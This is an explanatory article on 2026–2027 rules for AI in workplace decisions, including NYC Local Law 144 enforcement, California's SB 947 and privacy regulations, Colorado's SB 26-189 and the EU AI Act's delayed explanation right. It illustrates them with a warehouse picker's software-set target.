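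In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law, Local Law 144, "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors criticized how the city handled complaints and found errors in its compliance reviews. They found 17 possible violations among 32 companies, where the city had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The city promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, Timko and Schmidt wrote in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Better reviews would catch employers that misread the rules, but the law would still define the tools it covers narrowly.

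### The rules that start in 2027

| | Starts | Covers | What the worker learns | Ways to challenge the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California, SB 947 | July 1, 2027 | Discipline and dismissal | That AI was "primarily used", what data it used and whom to ask | A human must check the decision using other information |
| California, privacy rules | January 1, 2027 | Significant decisions made without real human involvement | How the system processed their data, and its output | An opt-out or an appeal to a human, with exemptions |
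| Colorado, SB 26-189 | January 1, 2027 | Decisions about access to jobs or pay that software materially influences | What part the software played in an adverse decision | Correction of factual errors, and human review after an adverse outcome |
| EU, AI Act | December 2, 2027 | Decisions with significant effects that rely on a high-risk system | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | None in the article on explanations |

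### California's second attempt

California's legislature first passed a "No Robo Bosses Act", SB 7, in 2025. It would have required employers to tell workers about an automated system before using it for decisions about their jobs. Governor Newsom vetoed it that October, objecting that it would impose notice requirements on even businesses using harmless tools.

Newsom signed a successor, SB 947, on September 30, 2026, along with other workplace bills sponsored by the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026). Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. If they rely on one "primarily", a human reviewer must corroborate the result with other information, such as a manager's evaluation or the personnel file, according to Bot Mutiny's *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026). The worker must get a written notice that describes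 the data and names a person who can explain the decision further. The reviewer's information must come from outside the system, according to Employment Practices Solutions' *No Robo Bosses (SB 947)* (2026).

This is a stronger check than a manager's signature. If the picker's supervisor knew that a conveyor had failed that morning, the reviewer would have a reason to drop the warning. But if the supervisor's evaluation rests on the same scanner records the software used, it will add no new evidence. The reviewer could also confirm that the picker was slow without asking whether 100 was a sensible target. The notice would tell the picker that the software used distance, weight and past speed, but not that working fast last month raised the target.

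Much will depend on the word "primarily". An employer whose managers often dismiss the software's warnings could argue that it relies primarily on their judgment and so owes workers neither the review nor the notice.

California's AB 701 already limits work quotas, whether a person or a model sets them. Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center overlooked it when she called the existing situation "the wild west" with "literally no rules of the road" (quoted in Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). One of the state's new laws bans the use of AI to predict workers' emotional states. The EU has banned emotion recognition at work since February 2025.

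### California's privacy rules

California's regulations on automated decisions under its consumer privacy law come closer to requiring an explanation than AB 701, the state's warehouse quota law. From January 2027, a covered business must tell people how an automated system processed their information to produce a result, including the parameters and the specific output, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026). A warehouse picker could apparently ask how past speed affected the target, which AB 701 doesn't provide for.

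The rules apply only if the system "substantially replaces" human decision-making. They don't cover a system if a human reviewer knows how to interpret its output, analyzes it along with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. These conditions should be hard to meet with a token review.

They also mean that workers lose the right to information if the review is genuine. That is reasonable for a warning, since a capable reviewer may catch a mistake. It makes less sense for the target, because a manager can review every warning carefully and never see how the model calculated the target of 100. A worker who wanted to challenge the target would still need the explanation.

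Businesses must also offer either a way to opt out of the automated decision or an appeal to someone who can overturn it. They are exempt when they use a system solely to assess ability in hiring, provided the system works and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. The final regulations similarly exempt systems that only assign work or set pay. A warehouse worker therefore probably can't opt out of software that chooses their aisles, even if those aisles determine whether the worker meets the target.

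### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. The state repealed and replaced it with SB 26-189 on May 14, 2026, according to LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026).

It is harder for employers to avoid the new law by adding a human reviewer, because it covers technology used to "make, guide or assist" a decision. The technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. A dismissal that a manager approved on the software's recommendation should be covered. A written warning may not be, because an adverse outcome has to deny, end or materially reduce access to an opportunity, or impose materially worse terms.

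After an adverse outcome, the employer must describe the decision in plain language, including the part the software played. The worker can then ask how to correct factual errors in the data, but can't correct opinions, predictions or scores. If the system had recorded 20 metres per item when the picker really walked 26, the picker could get the distance changed. The target of 100 is a prediction, so the picker couldn't use this right to dispute it. The picker could try to raise that objection in the meaningful human review that the law also provides for after an adverse outcome.

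Colorado's attorney general published draft rules in October 2026 and promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations," but business groups wanted more certainty. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations or, failing that, for the state to phase in the duties, starting with human review. The Chamber has a point that a promise of leniency doesn't bind the state later. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organizations asked for stronger rules at the same stage.

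It is unclear how much will change on January 1. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported that enforcement was suspended after xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 law. But the Chamber was still asking for a delay more than two weeks later, and in late November Zweifel-Keegan described January 1 as the deadline without mentioning a suspension.

### The EU AI Act's delayed right to an explanation

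The AI Act treats software for managing workers as "high-risk". That includes systems that allocate tasks, monitor or evaluate performance, or influence promotion and dismissal, according to the law firm Ogletree. Under Article 86, a person can ask the employer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

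The right also applies to decisions that aren't fully automated, so it covers the picker whose manager approved the software's proposal. It requires less explanation than the GDPR does in the cases the GDPR covers. An employer might satisfy it by writing that the software compared the picker's speed with a target and a manager confirmed the warning. The courts will have to decide whether "main elements" includes the reasons for the target. The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right, so app-based workers will mostly rely on the Platform Work Directive.

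The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026. Nine days before that, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which delayed the duties until December 2, 2027 for systems used in employment. The EU argued that technical standards and national supervisors were not ready and that compliance was costing companies more than expected.

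The article on explanations is in a different chapter, and the Omnibus did not change its date. It has formally applied since August 2026, but it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define them don't apply until December 2027. A worker who asked for an explanation now would therefore probably not get one. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) interprets the timetable the same way.

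Employers' duties to inform workers and their representatives before using such a system apply from the same new date, according to Cuatrecasas' *The Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The law firm notes that existing national duties continue, including Spanish employers' duty to inform works councils about algorithms. The GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions still apply.

The delay may last longer for systems already in use. Under the amended law, a private employer's system in service before December 2, 2027 is exempt unless its design changes significantly after that date. An employer that installs a target-setting model in November 2027 could run it for years without owing anyone an explanation under the AI Act. Retraining makes the exemption harder to apply. In the picker's example, raising the weight on past speed from 0.3 to 0.35 raises the target by 5 items an hour, but an employer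 could reasonably argue the design is the same.
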